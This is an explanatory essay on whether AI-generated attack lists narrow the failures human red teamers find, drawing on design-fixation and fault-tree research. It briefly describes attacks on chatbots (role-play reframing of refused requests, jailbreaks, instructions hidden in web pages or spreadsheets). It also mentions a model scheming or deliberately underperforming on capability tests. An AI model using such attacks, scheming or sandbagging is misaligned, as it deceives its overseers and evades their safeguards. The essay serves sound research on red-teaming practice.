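# Does showing red teamers AI-generated attack ideas narrow the failures they go on to find?

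## Red teaming, AI-proposed lists and what narrowing would mean

Red teaming means searching a system for failures by acting as an attacker or a difficult user. It began in war games, where a red team played the enemy to expose weak points in a plan, and computer security later adopted it. In AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), red teams often look for inputs that make a model behave in undesirable ways. For example, a red teamer might ask a chatbot how to make a poison, get a refusal, and then ask again in the voice of a novelist or in another language, noting which version the chatbot answers.

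Red teamers can now use an AI-proposed list, which is a set of attack ideas, threats or suspected problems that an AI writes and a person sees before or during their own search. The list saves time and may include ideas the person would never have had. But it may also keep their attention on what it contains, so that they find a narrower range of failures than they would have without it.

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, explains red teaming with the example of a bank vault. A bank that fears burglars gives its red team lockpicks and rope, while one that fears someone persuading an employee to open the vault gives the team personnel files. Either team may do good work and still leave the other danger untested. The bank's choice amounts to a threat model, a description of the system, its possible weaknesses and the people who might bring them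 out, and it determines which tests the team may run. Teams often report their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce a failure. This figure makes systems easy to compare, but it doesn't measure variety, so a team that repeats one working trick a hundred times has a rate of 100%.

### How red teamers work

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 practitioners in China, including company red teamers, contractors, university researchers and a product manager. They describe a four-step workflow: guessing which harms a system might cause, designing ways to provoke them, running the attacks and proposing repairs. In companies, testers are often given the guesses in advance. One participant, at a social media platform, belonged to a team of four who divided up a list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it. Another, an outside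 expert testing a government chatbot, received four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether the system would reproduce them. Ren and colleagues warn that work built around compliance risks tunnel vision. A list can therefore confine a search even if no AI wrote it.

Of the 15 red teamers in the study, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which participants called inaccurate or ill-suited to their needs. One who did use AI did not have enough convincing false stories to feed into a system, so they used ChatGPT to rewrite each story into many variants, and the whole team adopted the method. This is a more modest use of AI than having it propose new lines of attack, because a person had already supplied the idea.

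Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people, 15 of them PhD students, who build or reuse collections of attack prompts for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Twenty of the 22 saw red teaming as exploring a space of prompts too large to cover fully, and they judged the work by attack success rate, coverage and diversity. Some added that coverage can mislead because many prompts differ by only a few words. One participant deliberately combined LLM-written and human-written prompts because the LLM's reached more topics and the human ones were subtler.

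Penetration testers, who break into computer networks with the owner's permission, report much heavier use of AI than participants in the Chinese interviews. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 167 people with experience of the work, and 95.2% had used LLM-based tools for it in the previous twelve months. For analysing vulnerabilities and choosing a direction of attack, 92.9% of those who answered used the tools in more than a quarter of cases. The difference from the interviews may come from the trade or the date, or from the survey's having spread through security communities and word of mouth, which could have attracted enthusiasts. Even allowing for that, testers clearly use AI when deciding where to look. Of the LLM users, 74.8% said that they substantially check a model's assessments, exploits or suggestions before building on them, which catches wrong suggestions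 but does little to reveal attacks the model left out.

### What a safety-case reviewer does

A safety-case reviewer also looks for failures, but in an argument. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its author breaks a broad claim ("deploying this model poses no unacceptable risk") into narrower ones and attaches evidence to each. The reviewer looks for defeaters, reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference in the case. One defeater might be that a model deliberately underperformed on a test of dangerous abilities.

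*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people reviewed a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns. The team then examined its scope and logic, brainstormed ways the model could do harm, weighed the evidence and wrote counter-cases, which are arguments against the parts the case most depends on. Two members each took a branch of the argument, listed the defeaters they found and criticised each other's work. The review took about four person-months.

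The reviewers recommend working out the routes to harm before studying anyone else's analysis, because the developer's or a colleague's can bias what a reviewer thinks of. An AI's analysis could presumably do the same. But their advice comes from one review, which had no comparison group that read the developer's analysis first.

### How an AI-proposed list reaches them

AI-generated attack ideas reach testers most directly through the interface they work in. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, built an interface for people who audit a shopping assistant, a chatbot that recommends products. The auditor chooses a product and the kinds of failure to look for, and may add a shopper to impersonate. A model then offers three probes, or test messages, each with the name of an attack strategy and a one-sentence rationale. In one probe, a shopper whose mother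 cannot afford her medication asks which supplements could replace it. The auditor can send a probe unchanged, edit it, ask for others or ignore it. The model works from a fixed table of strategies, so auditors working separately receive ideas drawn from the same set. Other tools do something similar. Of 23 that CSET surveyed, five could not attack a system themselves and only assisted testers, for example by generating prompts.

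Red teamers may also be given a list earlier, in their briefing. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. Some instructions contained no examples, some suggested topics or strategies, and some included complete worked attacks. They conclude that instructions "implicitly bound" the harms an exercise can surface. Their experiment bears on this only indirectly, because it used AI models as attackers and measured attack success rate. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples, but this doesn't show how many kinds of failure the attackers found.

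Security engineers have long used lists in threat modelling, the practice of going through a system's design and asking what could go wrong at each part. Microsoft's STRIDE scheme gives them six headings: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier evaluation which found that analysts who follow STRIDE still miss threats. The paper also reports a trial of three newer methods on one company's email-processing and reporting system, which uses LLMs. The methods identified different threats and offered limited help with some categories of risk, notably the software supply chain and the human side of security. An AI could write a fresh threat list for each new system, but analysts who all received the same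 list would start with the same gaps.

For a safety-case reviewer, the equivalent of a list of attack ideas is a set of draft objections. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist of defeaters for arguments that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. It also uses LLMs in place of a panel of human experts to estimate probabilities. A reviewer who asked a model to write the checklist as well would go one step further.

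### One tester's breadth and a group's coverage

Whether a list narrows the search depends on whether we measure one person's search or the whole group's. Individual breadth is the number of different kinds of attack or failure one person covers. Collective coverage is the number the whole group covers, counting each kind once. A list can increase one of these while reducing the other.

In an invented example, ten testers attack the same chatbot, each making one attempt per attack type they choose. Without a list, each tries three types, and because their choices only partly overlap, the group covers twelve. Ten similar testers then receive an AI-proposed list of five of those twelve types. Nine try everything on the list, and the tenth replaces one item with an idea of their own. Each tester now tries five types instead of three, but the group covers only six instead of twelve.

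Suppose also that four of the twelve types always work against this chatbot and the other eight never do. Two of the four are on the list. In the group without a list, two testers happened to try each of the four. In the group with the list, the tenth tester replaced one type that does not work with another that does not work.

| Invented example | No list | Shared list |
|---|---|---|
| Attack types each tester tries (individual breadth) | 3 | 5 |
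| Attack types the group tries (collective coverage) | 12 | 6 |
| Successful attempts | 8 of 30 | 20 of 50 |
| Attack success rate | 27% | 40% |
| Different weaknesses found | 4 | 2 |

The group with the AI-proposed list missed two off-list failures, which are real failures that no item on the list points to. A manager could not learn of them from that group's results, and would conclude from reading the individual testers' logs or comparing the attack success rates that the list had helped.

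The same list can widen a group's coverage if its testers would otherwise have tried fewer types of attack. If the ten testers without a list had all tried the same three familiar tricks, the list would have doubled coverage, from three types to six. The count also depends on how finely one divides attacks into types, which is a separate measurement problem.

### The argument that a list narrows the search

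The worry about AI-proposed lists rests on five premises.

1. Examples pull later ideas toward themselves. Researchers call this design fixation: people stick to features of an example they have seen, often without noticing, when other solutions are open.
2. People overlook what a list omits. A tester who reaches the end of the list may take the search to be complete.
3. A shared source makes different people alike, so that their searches overlap more than they otherwise would.
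4. These effects survive in red teaming, where the target system gives feedback on every attempt.
5. What is lost outweighs what the list adds.

If all five hold, a team with a list does worse than it would have done without one. The argument can fail at several points. Fixation and neglect of omissions affect each person's search, and a team might compensate for both if its members missed different things. A shared source of ideas removes that protection, because everyone then tends to miss the same things.

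How far research on design and invention applies to red teaming depends on the premise about feedback. A chatbot replies to a tester within seconds, while a designer gets no reply from a sketch. A refusal prompts the tester to try something else, and an odd reply may suggest an attack that wasn't on any list. But feedback could also narrow the search further, since success with a listed attack encourages the tester to try close variants of it.

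The final premise compares a list's benefits with its drawbacks, and a list could narrow a search in some ways and still be worth having. The comparison has to consider how serious the failures are as well as how many are found, because one serious failure that isn't on the list may matter more than ten minor ones the list helped uncover.

### The rival view

Red teamers can search narrowly without a list too. Park and colleagues designed their suggestions to widen the search, and cite earlier work in which red teaming looked more improvised than systematic. Auditors may rely on intuition, which limits the attacks they consider, and beginners may know few tactics. Experience can also narrow the search. One participant told Ren and colleagues that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to try attacks suggested by that training, and so become less creative and run into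 the developers' defences. Barrett, Fox and colleagues want outsiders to challenge safety cases because developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

An AI-proposed list should be compared with the search that real testers would have made in the same hours, with their habits and keyword lists. By that comparison, five unfamiliar ideas might widen the whole group's search. Much may depend on how the AI assistance is designed. The position paper *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) accepts that automation can improve red teaming but warns that poor design may constrain the people who do it.

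Both sides can accept that a list widens the range an individual tester covers, especially a beginner. They disagree about how it affects the range a group covers together and whether testers still find failures that aren't on the list. Defenders of lists expect testers to get through the obvious attacks sooner and use the time saved to look beyond them, while critics expect testers to stay close to the list.

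## Design fixation: what examples do to later ideas

The argument that an AI-proposed list narrows a search assumes that seeing examples makes people's later ideas more like those examples. Most of the evidence comes from engineering design and from psychology experiments in which students draw imaginary objects. Jansson and Smith coined the term "design fixation" in a 1991 paper. Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso (2017), in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?*, use the term more broadly, for any case in which an unconscious bias limits the solutions a designer explores, whether or not the result is bad.

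Few experimenters have measured the range of solutions directly. Most have counted how often features of an example reappear in people's ideas, which is easier to score but does not measure range.

### Jansson and Smith's experiments

Smith's *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas* describes experiments from 1991 in which engineering students designed a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people or an inexpensive spill-proof coffee cup. Half saw a sample design first, and half saw only the brief. Both groups produced the same number of designs, but the students who had seen the sample were far more likely to use its features.

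Students copied features from the example even when the features were bad. The sample coffee cup had a mouthpiece and a leaky straw. The experimenters pointed out both and prohibited them, but students who had seen the sample still drew cups with straws and mouthpieces. In another experiment, designs by participants who had seen an example also scored lower on measures of creativity. Professional engineers also tended to copy, so training did not prevent it.

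The measuring cup task is closer to the worry about red teaming. A blind person filling a cup needs some protection against overfilling it, but the sample design had no overflow device, and students who saw it tended to leave one out too. Red teamers might similarly miss a failure that is absent from the list of attack ideas they were shown. The comparison is inexact because a finished design implies that its parts are sufficient, whereas a list headed "some attacks to try" need not imply that it is complete.

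### Toys and alien creatures

Engineers might copy an example because they can't think of another way to solve the problem. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, therefore used tasks with no problem to solve. They gave 94 psychology students 20 minutes to invent new toys and 20 minutes to invent creatures for a planet like Earth. Before each task, half the students studied three examples for 90 seconds, and the experimenters then took the examples away. The three creatures looked different but all had four legs, two antennae and a tail. All three toys used a ball and electronics and involved a lot of physical activity.

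Students in both groups invented about three toys and three creatures each. On average, 15% of a student's creatures had a tail if the student had seen no examples, and 37% did if the student had seen them. The share of creatures with antennae rose from 5% to 17%, and the share of toys with balls rose from 11% to 31%. Four legs and electronics became only slightly more common, and those two differences could have been due to chance. Averaged over the three features, conformity to the examples rose from 11% to 24% for creatures and from 22% to 35% for toys. These differences are roughly 0.7 and 0.6 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call medium-sized effects.

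In a second experiment, with 91 students, some of the tasks began 23 minutes after their examples were shown. The delay did not significantly reduce conformity. A third experiment, which used only the creature task, tested whether students were copying because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. One group was told that the examples were among the best ideas people had had and that similar ideas would be preferable. Another was told that such examples restrict creativity and that their own ideas should be as different as possible.

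| Group (20 students each) | Antennae | Tail | Four legs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 20% | 16% | 13% | 16% |
| Examples, no further instruction | 21% | 34% | 20% | 25% |
| Examples, told to differ from them | 23% | 53% | 22% | 33% |
| Examples, told to resemble them | 31% | 62% | 39% | 44% |

Students who heard the warning still conformed clearly more than students who had seen no examples. They also averaged higher than students who had seen examples without a warning, 33% against 25%, but that difference may be chance. The groups were small, and in this experiment even the effect of seeing examples without a warning fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result is good evidence that a simple warning doesn't remove the effect of examples, but poor evidence that it makes the effect worse.

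Marsh, Landau and Hicks (1996), in *How Examples May (and May Not) Constrain Creativity*, ran three more experiments of this kind and found conformity in all of them, with more conformity when people saw more examples. But they found no sign that the examples had constrained the number of ideas, how elaborate the designs were or the features that the examples did not share. A creature can have the same antennae and tail as the examples and still differ from them in other ways. Similarly, a red teamer may borrow the role-play framing from a suggested attack and use it to look for several unrelated kinds of harm. Copying shows that an example has influenced someone, but one has to count the kinds of idea separately to learn whether the person covered less.

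### Fewer kinds of idea, but more novel ones

*Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) is a meta-analysis that statistically pools the results of 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced more ideas related to those examples, and their ideas fell into fewer categories. This is the most direct support for the premise, because the number of categories is close to what individual breadth means in red teaming.

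The same analysis also supports those who defend lists. People produced more novel ideas after seeing examples, and the more closely they copied, the better their solutions tended to be. Both benefits grew when people saw fewer examples and less common ones, and a single uncommon example helped most. Sio and colleagues suggest that such an example may lead people to search one remote part of the problem in depth instead of moving between different parts.

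Suppose someone suggests that a red teamer hide an instruction in a spreadsheet that the chatbot will summarise, which is an unusual idea. The red teamer might spend the whole afternoon trying hidden columns, cell comments and formulas, and find three failures that no colleague would have thought of, but never ask the chatbot for medical advice. By the standards of design research, their ideas would be novel and of good quality. Their manager's view would depend on whether someone else was covering medical advice.

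An AI-proposed list often differs from the single uncommon example that worked best, because it usually has several items and many may be attacks that any experienced tester would know. The pooled results suggest that such a list would increase novelty less. They don't imply that a list should always be short, because the items on a red-teaming list are also tests that somebody needs to run, and an attack left off the list may not be tested.

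### Why examples have this effect

Smith attributes fixation to memory. Each time a person recalls something, it becomes easier to recall again, and the alternatives become relatively harder to recall. Someone who has just read the word ANALOGY has great difficulty completing the fragment A_L_ _GY as ALLERGY, because ANALOGY keeps coming to mind. In Smith and Tindell's experiments, people struggled even after an explicit warning not to think about the earlier words. On this account, a red teamer who has read about role-play attacks can't easily recall the many other attacks they know.

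If memory is the cause, a delay should matter, but results conflict. Smith expects a break to help because the blocking idea fades, and reports that it does for some word puzzles. The 23-minute gap in the creature experiments made no significant difference, while Marsh, Landau and Hicks found more conformity after a delay. They point out that models of inadvertent plagiarism predict such an increase, because people remember an idea but forget where it came from and take it for their own. The two versions of the memory account lead to opposite advice. If examples block other ideas, a tester should read the list and put it away, but if testers forget where their ideas came from, they should keep the list in view so they can check. Perttula and Liikkanen (2006), in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, cite a 2002 experiment by Landau and colleagues that supports keeping the examples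 visible.

People might instead take an example as a hint of what is wanted. In that case, telling them to differ should remove the effect, and telling them to conform should add little, because they would already be conforming. The third creature experiment contradicted both predictions, and people's use of straws despite the prohibition also counts against the idea. Still, these results show only that fixation can occur without a hint. Students told to produce similar ideas did so, and their average of 44% was the highest of any group. Testers may take a list in their employer's official tool as that sort of instruction, even if nobody intends it. Company testers interviewed by Ren and colleagues had divided up a keyword list, and they had good reason to think that covering the keywords was their job.

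Perttula and Liikkanen offer a less worrying explanation. People asked for ideas usually begin with the most common ones and then move on to less obvious ones. If the examples already contain the common ideas, people who see them can no longer contribute those ideas as their own. Researchers then count fewer new ideas from them, even though the examples haven't impaired their thinking.

To test this, Perttula and Liikkanen asked 16 mechanical engineering students to think aloud while designing devices that would water a house plant during its owner's holiday. Eight had four examples in front of them throughout: bags of water to puncture, a melting ice cube, a pot that releases vapour and an electric pump on a timer. Perttula and Liikkanen told them not to copy these. The researchers split every design into four parts (where the water comes from, what regulates it, how it reaches the plant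 and what powers the device) and counted the different solutions to each.

| Average per student | Four examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| Categories of solution | 12.9 | 13.0 |
| Categories counted as new | 6.0 | 13.0 |

The students who saw examples did not use the examples' categories more often than the other students did. The groups differed significantly only in the number of new categories. Perttula and Liikkanen concluded that the examples had used up some of the available ideas but had not caused unconscious copying.

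Much of that difference comes from how categories were counted. Students without examples had nothing to repeat, so all 13 of their categories counted as new, including those that happened to match the examples. Nearly half of their ideas, for instance, used a separate water tank, as did the example with the pump. In total, the two groups covered almost the same number of categories. These figures don't show how many categories outside the examples each group covered, which is what a red team would want to know. With eight people in each group, the study also had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Smith and colleagues found, so the absence of copying is weak evidence.

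Still, the think-aloud recordings showed, as finished drawings can't, that students often reused ideas deliberately and that the examples prompted new ones. Students with examples openly built 64% of their ideas on an earlier one, compared with 57% for students without examples. A designer who keeps the pump and changes the water source is reusing an idea deliberately and making progress. In 13 cases, a student referred to an example just before producing a solution that wasn't in it. These cases account for about a quarter of the group's new solutions.

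Whether fixation is a problem for red teaming depends largely on which of these explanations is right. If a list only uses up ideas that testers would have had, it does no harm, because someone will run the listed attacks anyway and the testers can begin with less obvious ones. If it blocks other ideas, testers miss off-list failures they would otherwise have found. An experiment could separate the two explanations by counting how many off-list categories people cover with and without the list. People with the list should cover fewer of them if it blocks ideas, and at least as many if it only uses them up.

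### Which examples narrow the search

Familiar examples seem to cause the most fixation. *Fixation Effects* (Purcell, Williams and colleagues, 1993) reports that attempts to repeat Jansson and Smith's result mostly failed. Where fixation did seem to occur, it was closely tied to people's familiarity with existing designs. Reviewing this and related work, Perttula and Liikkanen note that designers became fixated only on examples whose principles belonged to their own expertise. Mechanical engineers who see a pump, for instance, may draw on other things they know about pumps, but they have less knowledge to draw on when an example comes from an unfamiliar field.

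Purcell's result suggests that a list of well-known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) might fixate experienced red teamers more than beginners. If so, managers couldn't rely on experts to think beyond the list. But none of these studies involved attacking a system, and experts may also dismiss a familiar suggestion immediately because they have tried it so often.

In *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design*, Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011) distinguish restrictive examples from expansive ones. A restrictive example leaves the definition and attributes of the object being designed unchanged, while an expansive example adds an unexpected attribute that changes what the object can be. In two studies, people who saw a restrictive example proposed less original solutions than people who saw an expansive one.

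In red teaming, a restrictive suggestion might be to rephrase a refused question as part of a short story. The attacker is still a user typing into a chat window, and the ideas that follow are probably other kinds of story. An expansive suggestion might be to plant instructions on a web page that the chatbot will read, so the attacker never talks to it. That single suggestion changes what the tester thinks an attack is. A tester who accepts it has to ask what else the system reads, who can write to those sources, and whether emails or calendar entries would work too.

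The distinction is easier to apply afterwards than in advance, because what counts as unexpected depends on the reader. A security specialist, for example, would find planted instructions routine. The result from Agogué and colleagues also compares one kind of example with another, so it doesn't establish that an expansive example is better than no example.

People can also pick up a theme from examples without copying any particular feature. Marsh, Bink and Hicks (1999), in *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task*, showed people examples whose shared features all had to do with hostility. People then gave their own creations hostile features that had appeared in none of the examples. By analogy, testers shown only requests for dangerous information might invent more such requests and overlook a chatbot that flatters users or gives them bad financial advice. Comparing their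 prompts with the examples would reveal no copying.

### Problems with the experiments

Results in this field vary more than the pooled analysis might suggest. In *Inspiration and fixation*, Vasconcelos and Crilly (2016) compared 25 studies and found that, although the studies took a similar experimental approach, their methods and results varied greatly. Across the studies, experimenters had varied 14 different aspects of the examples and the design process. A pooled average over such studies gives the general direction of an effect but is a poor guide to its size in a new setting.

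An example suggests an idea, but it also shows people what an answer looks like. Many experimenters have reported that people who see an example produce fewer ideas, and have blamed fixation. Vasconcelos, Neroni and colleagues point out in *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments* that people who see no example tend to describe their ideas in little detail. They may simply have time for more of them. Someone who has just seen a labelled drawing with a paragraph of explanation may give each idea the same detail, and so finish fewer.

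Red-teaming managers could make the same mistake. If an AI-proposed list contains fully written attacks, with a persona and several turns of conversation, testers may write longer attacks and run fewer of them, even if the list has no effect on which kinds of failure they consider. An experimenter could check for this by giving the comparison group an example of the required format on an unrelated subject.

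Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso, reporting on a 2016 workshop that included Smith, describe fixation research as productive but rarely self-critical, and raise concerns about its concepts, methods and likely practical effect. Researchers have mostly studied physical products and the first stage of design, when people generate ideas for open-ended problems. A few have found similar effects in software, interaction and service design. These fields are somewhat nearer to red teaming, but people working in them are still making something rather than looking for failures.

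Copying from examples seems well established, despite Purcell's difficulties. Smith and colleagues found it in three experiments, Marsh, Landau and Hicks found it in three more with the same kind of task, and Chrysikou and Weisberg found it again in 2005 with two of the original design problems. The evidence that people cover fewer kinds of idea after seeing examples comes mainly from the pooled analysis. How much of that drop reflects fixation depends on whether each study discarded ideas that repeated the example, since discarding them automatically lowers the count.

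### When the task is to find faults

Sio and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which examples lead people to explore fewer categories but produce more novel ideas. This tradeoff suits designers better than red teams. A designer usually needs one good product, so exploring three approaches instead of six may do no harm if one of the three works well. Red teamers need to find many different failures, and any kind of attack that nobody tries could have revealed one.

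Copying is less of a problem in red teaming than in design. A designer who copies a forbidden straw into a coffee cup makes a worse cup, but a tester who runs an attack from the list has done something useful, even if the attack fails. Experimenters who apply the usual measure of fixation to red teamers would count running that attack as harmful.

The laboratory sessions were also short. Smith and colleagues' students had 20 minutes for each task and produced about three ideas. Perttula and Liikkanen's students produced about nine in the same time and showed no extra copying. Perttula and Liikkanen consider one possible explanation to be that fixation is strongest at the start and wears off as people work. A contractor with an hour and a quota is in much the same position as the students, but a red teamer with two weeks may stop fixating on a list of attack ideas by the second morning.

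A person without a list still starts with ideas from memory. Smith and colleagues describe earlier research by Ward in which people who based their imaginary creatures on a particular Earth animal were less inventive than people who did not, though no experimenter had shown them an example. *Need Something Different?* (George and Wiley, 2020) likewise describes a default tendency to rely too heavily on familiar or easily recalled information. A red teamer might rely in this way on a jailbreak that worked last month.

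Red teamers also learn whether each attempt worked, and an experiment by Luchins, which Smith describes, shows how success can narrow a search. People had to measure out water using three jars, A, B and C. In the first problem the jars held 8, 35 and 3 units and the target was 21, which people could reach by filling B, then pouring off A once and C twice (35 − 8 − 3 − 3 = 21). The same formula solves the next eight problems, and people typically discover it early and keep using it. In the ninth problem, with jars of 14, 36 and 8 and a target of 6, the formula still works, but A − C is much simpler. In the tenth, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the formula fails and A − C works, yet many people keep trying the formula. The habit came from their own successes, not from an example someone gave them. A jailbreak that works nine times could have the same effect on a tester, whether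 they invented it or found it on a list.

Chan, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Formulating or Fixating*, combined examples with feedback. Their 182 participants searched for oil on a grid of 100 by 100 squares. Clicking a square revealed its score, and the aim was to find the highest one. The grids had many separate peaks, so someone who always moved toward a slightly better score could get stuck on a low peak. The examples were squares whose scores were already known. Participants saw them marked on the grid, in a list or in a drop-down menu.

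People who saw the examples in a list did worst. They more often reported using an example as a direction to follow, and early in the search they tended to click close to where they had already been. People who saw the examples on the grid more often used them to understand the whole area before deciding where to explore. The task required no specialist knowledge, so blocked memories probably don't explain the difference. The list seems to have encouraged people to search near a promising result before they understood the whole area.

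This study is closer to red teaming than the coffee cup study is, and it suggests that a plain list may be a poor way to present attack ideas. A tool could instead place each suggestion on a map of attack types and show which areas nobody has tried. But Chan and colleagues compared different ways of showing examples, so we can't tell from their result whether a list is worse than no examples. Their participants were also looking for a single highest score. A red teamer who has to find the worst failure faces a similar task, but one who has to find as many kinds of failure as possible has a reason to move on from a productive area early.

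## Incomplete lists: why people overlook what a list leaves out

A list can narrow a search even if nobody copies from it. A tester might run ten suggested attacks, vary each of them inventively, and then stop because the list doesn't suggest an eleventh. This problem differs from design fixation, which comes from ideas people have seen. To overcome it, the tester has to notice that the list is incomplete and then think of what is missing.

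Some of the earliest evidence comes from research on hazards such as nuclear power. Reactor accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate their probability by counting them, so engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes, then into their causes. They estimate a probability for each small event and combine the estimates. A cause missing from the tree adds nothing to the total. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe a fire at the Browns Ferry reactor in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. An engineer who treated the five systems as independent would have judged it almost impossible for all of them to fail together.

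### A car that won't start

In 1978 the same three researchers tested whether people notice when a fault tree is missing large branches. They chose a failure familiar to their student participants, a car that doesn't start. The full tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. These branches were divided into more detailed causes, such as lights left on or loose connections. A seventh branch, "all other problems", had nothing under it.

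The students imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many delays came from each branch. Some saw the full tree, and others saw a version with three of the six named branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

Removing a branch from a drawing doesn't stop cars from failing for that reason. Students who saw a pruned tree should therefore have moved the missing branches' share into "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues report how much they moved:

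| Estimated share of starting failures | Full tree (93 students) | Without starting, ignition and mischief (29 students) | Without battery, fuel and engine (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
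| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| Correct figure for "all other problems" | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Students with the full tree attributed 39% of failures to starting, ignition and mischief together. Students whose tree lacked those branches should have added all 39 percentage points to "all other problems", but they added only about six. They attributed the rest to the battery, the fuel system and the engine, rating each at least 50% more common than students with the full tree did. Students who saw the other pruned tree should have added 53 points to "all other problems" and added about 15.

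A second study gave the same result. People who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures, from all causes together, to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. A manager who reads a short AI-proposed list might similarly conclude that the chatbot has few weaknesses.

The researchers repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen mechanics saw the full tree and gave "all other problems" 6.0%. Sixteen saw the tree without starting, ignition and mischief and gave that category 21.5%, but the correct figure was 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That is a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share to "all other problems", while students who saw the same tree moved 16%. But the groups were small, and the mechanics still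 failed to account for more than half of what was missing.

If a red team divided 100 hours of testing according to the students' judgements of the pruned tree, it would spend 14 hours on causes outside the list instead of 47. Using the mechanics' judgements, it would spend 22 instead of 44. Nobody in the experiment searched for a fault, and testers don't have to divide their time by probability, but they make a similar judgement when they decide how long to keep looking after the last item on a list. Heading the list "some attacks to try" may not help much, because the students underestimated the missing causes despite an explicit warning that their list was incomplete and an empty branch to remind them of it.

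### Why the missing causes stay out of mind

Slovic and colleagues attribute the result to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A named branch gives people examples, but they have to think of their own to give "all other problems" its proper share.

The same habit may appear outside the laboratory. In earlier studies, students and members of the League of Women Voters judged how often 41 causes of death occur in the United States. Combs and Slovic then counted reports of those causes in two American newspapers. Diabetes and emphysema hardly ever appeared, and people greatly underestimated both. Homicide appeared constantly, and people thought it about as common as death by stroke, which killed roughly eleven times as many. Judged deaths and reported deaths correlated at about 0.70. Combs and Slovic point out that readers'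 opinions may influence what newspapers print, as well as being influenced by it. If the papers do shape opinion, they are in effect an incomplete list of ways to die. An AI-generated list of attacks could have a similar slant if the model learned mostly from attacks that people found interesting enough to write about.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, compared three explanations for the car result. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability). They may find the categories ambiguous and, for example, put a faulty ignition switch under "battery" because it seems electrical. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. To tell these explanations apart, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible their cover story was and had people produce causes and sort causes into categories. They concluded that availability is a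 broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that ambiguity sometimes adds to it.

Each explanation suggests a different remedy for red teaming. Clearer headings would help if ambiguity were the main problem, and a frank statement about how the AI made the list would help if testers trusted the list too much. Neither would help much if testers couldn't think of the missing attacks.

In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen argue that these explanations are not enough. They suggest that people start by assigning equal probability to every category they are shown, then adjust too little toward what they believe. Across five studies, people's probability estimates changed with how the researchers divided up the possibilities. The bias was weaker among people who knew the subject better, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. If this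 is right, how an AI divides up its list matters as well as what it omits. A list with three entries about the wording of prompts and one about leaks of private data would make wording look like a larger part of the problem than if the three were merged.

However, equal shares alone can't easily explain the car result. With four branches, "all other problems" would start at 25%. A student who believed that 47% of failures lay outside the three named branches, and who adjusted too little from 25%, would answer somewhere between 25% and 47%, but the average answer was 14%. The other pruned group and the mechanics also averaged below 25%. These people apparently believed that little was missing, which again suggests that the absent causes hadn't come to mind. The equal-share account could still fit if people had divided the failures among all the detailed causes on the tree, because "all other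 problems" had no detailed causes under it and would have started near zero.

The tendency toward equal shares has held up fairly well. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four 2003 studies online with 603 Americans. One question asked whether Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week. That wording suggests two outcomes and draws estimates toward one half. Asking whether the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven outcomes and draws estimates toward one seventh. Most of the original findings reappeared, with weaker effects. But Ding and Feldman found no consistent support for the one study in which people chose between options instead of stating a probability. Red teamers also make a choice when they decide what to work on, so the effect on their choices could be smaller than the effect on their stated estimates.

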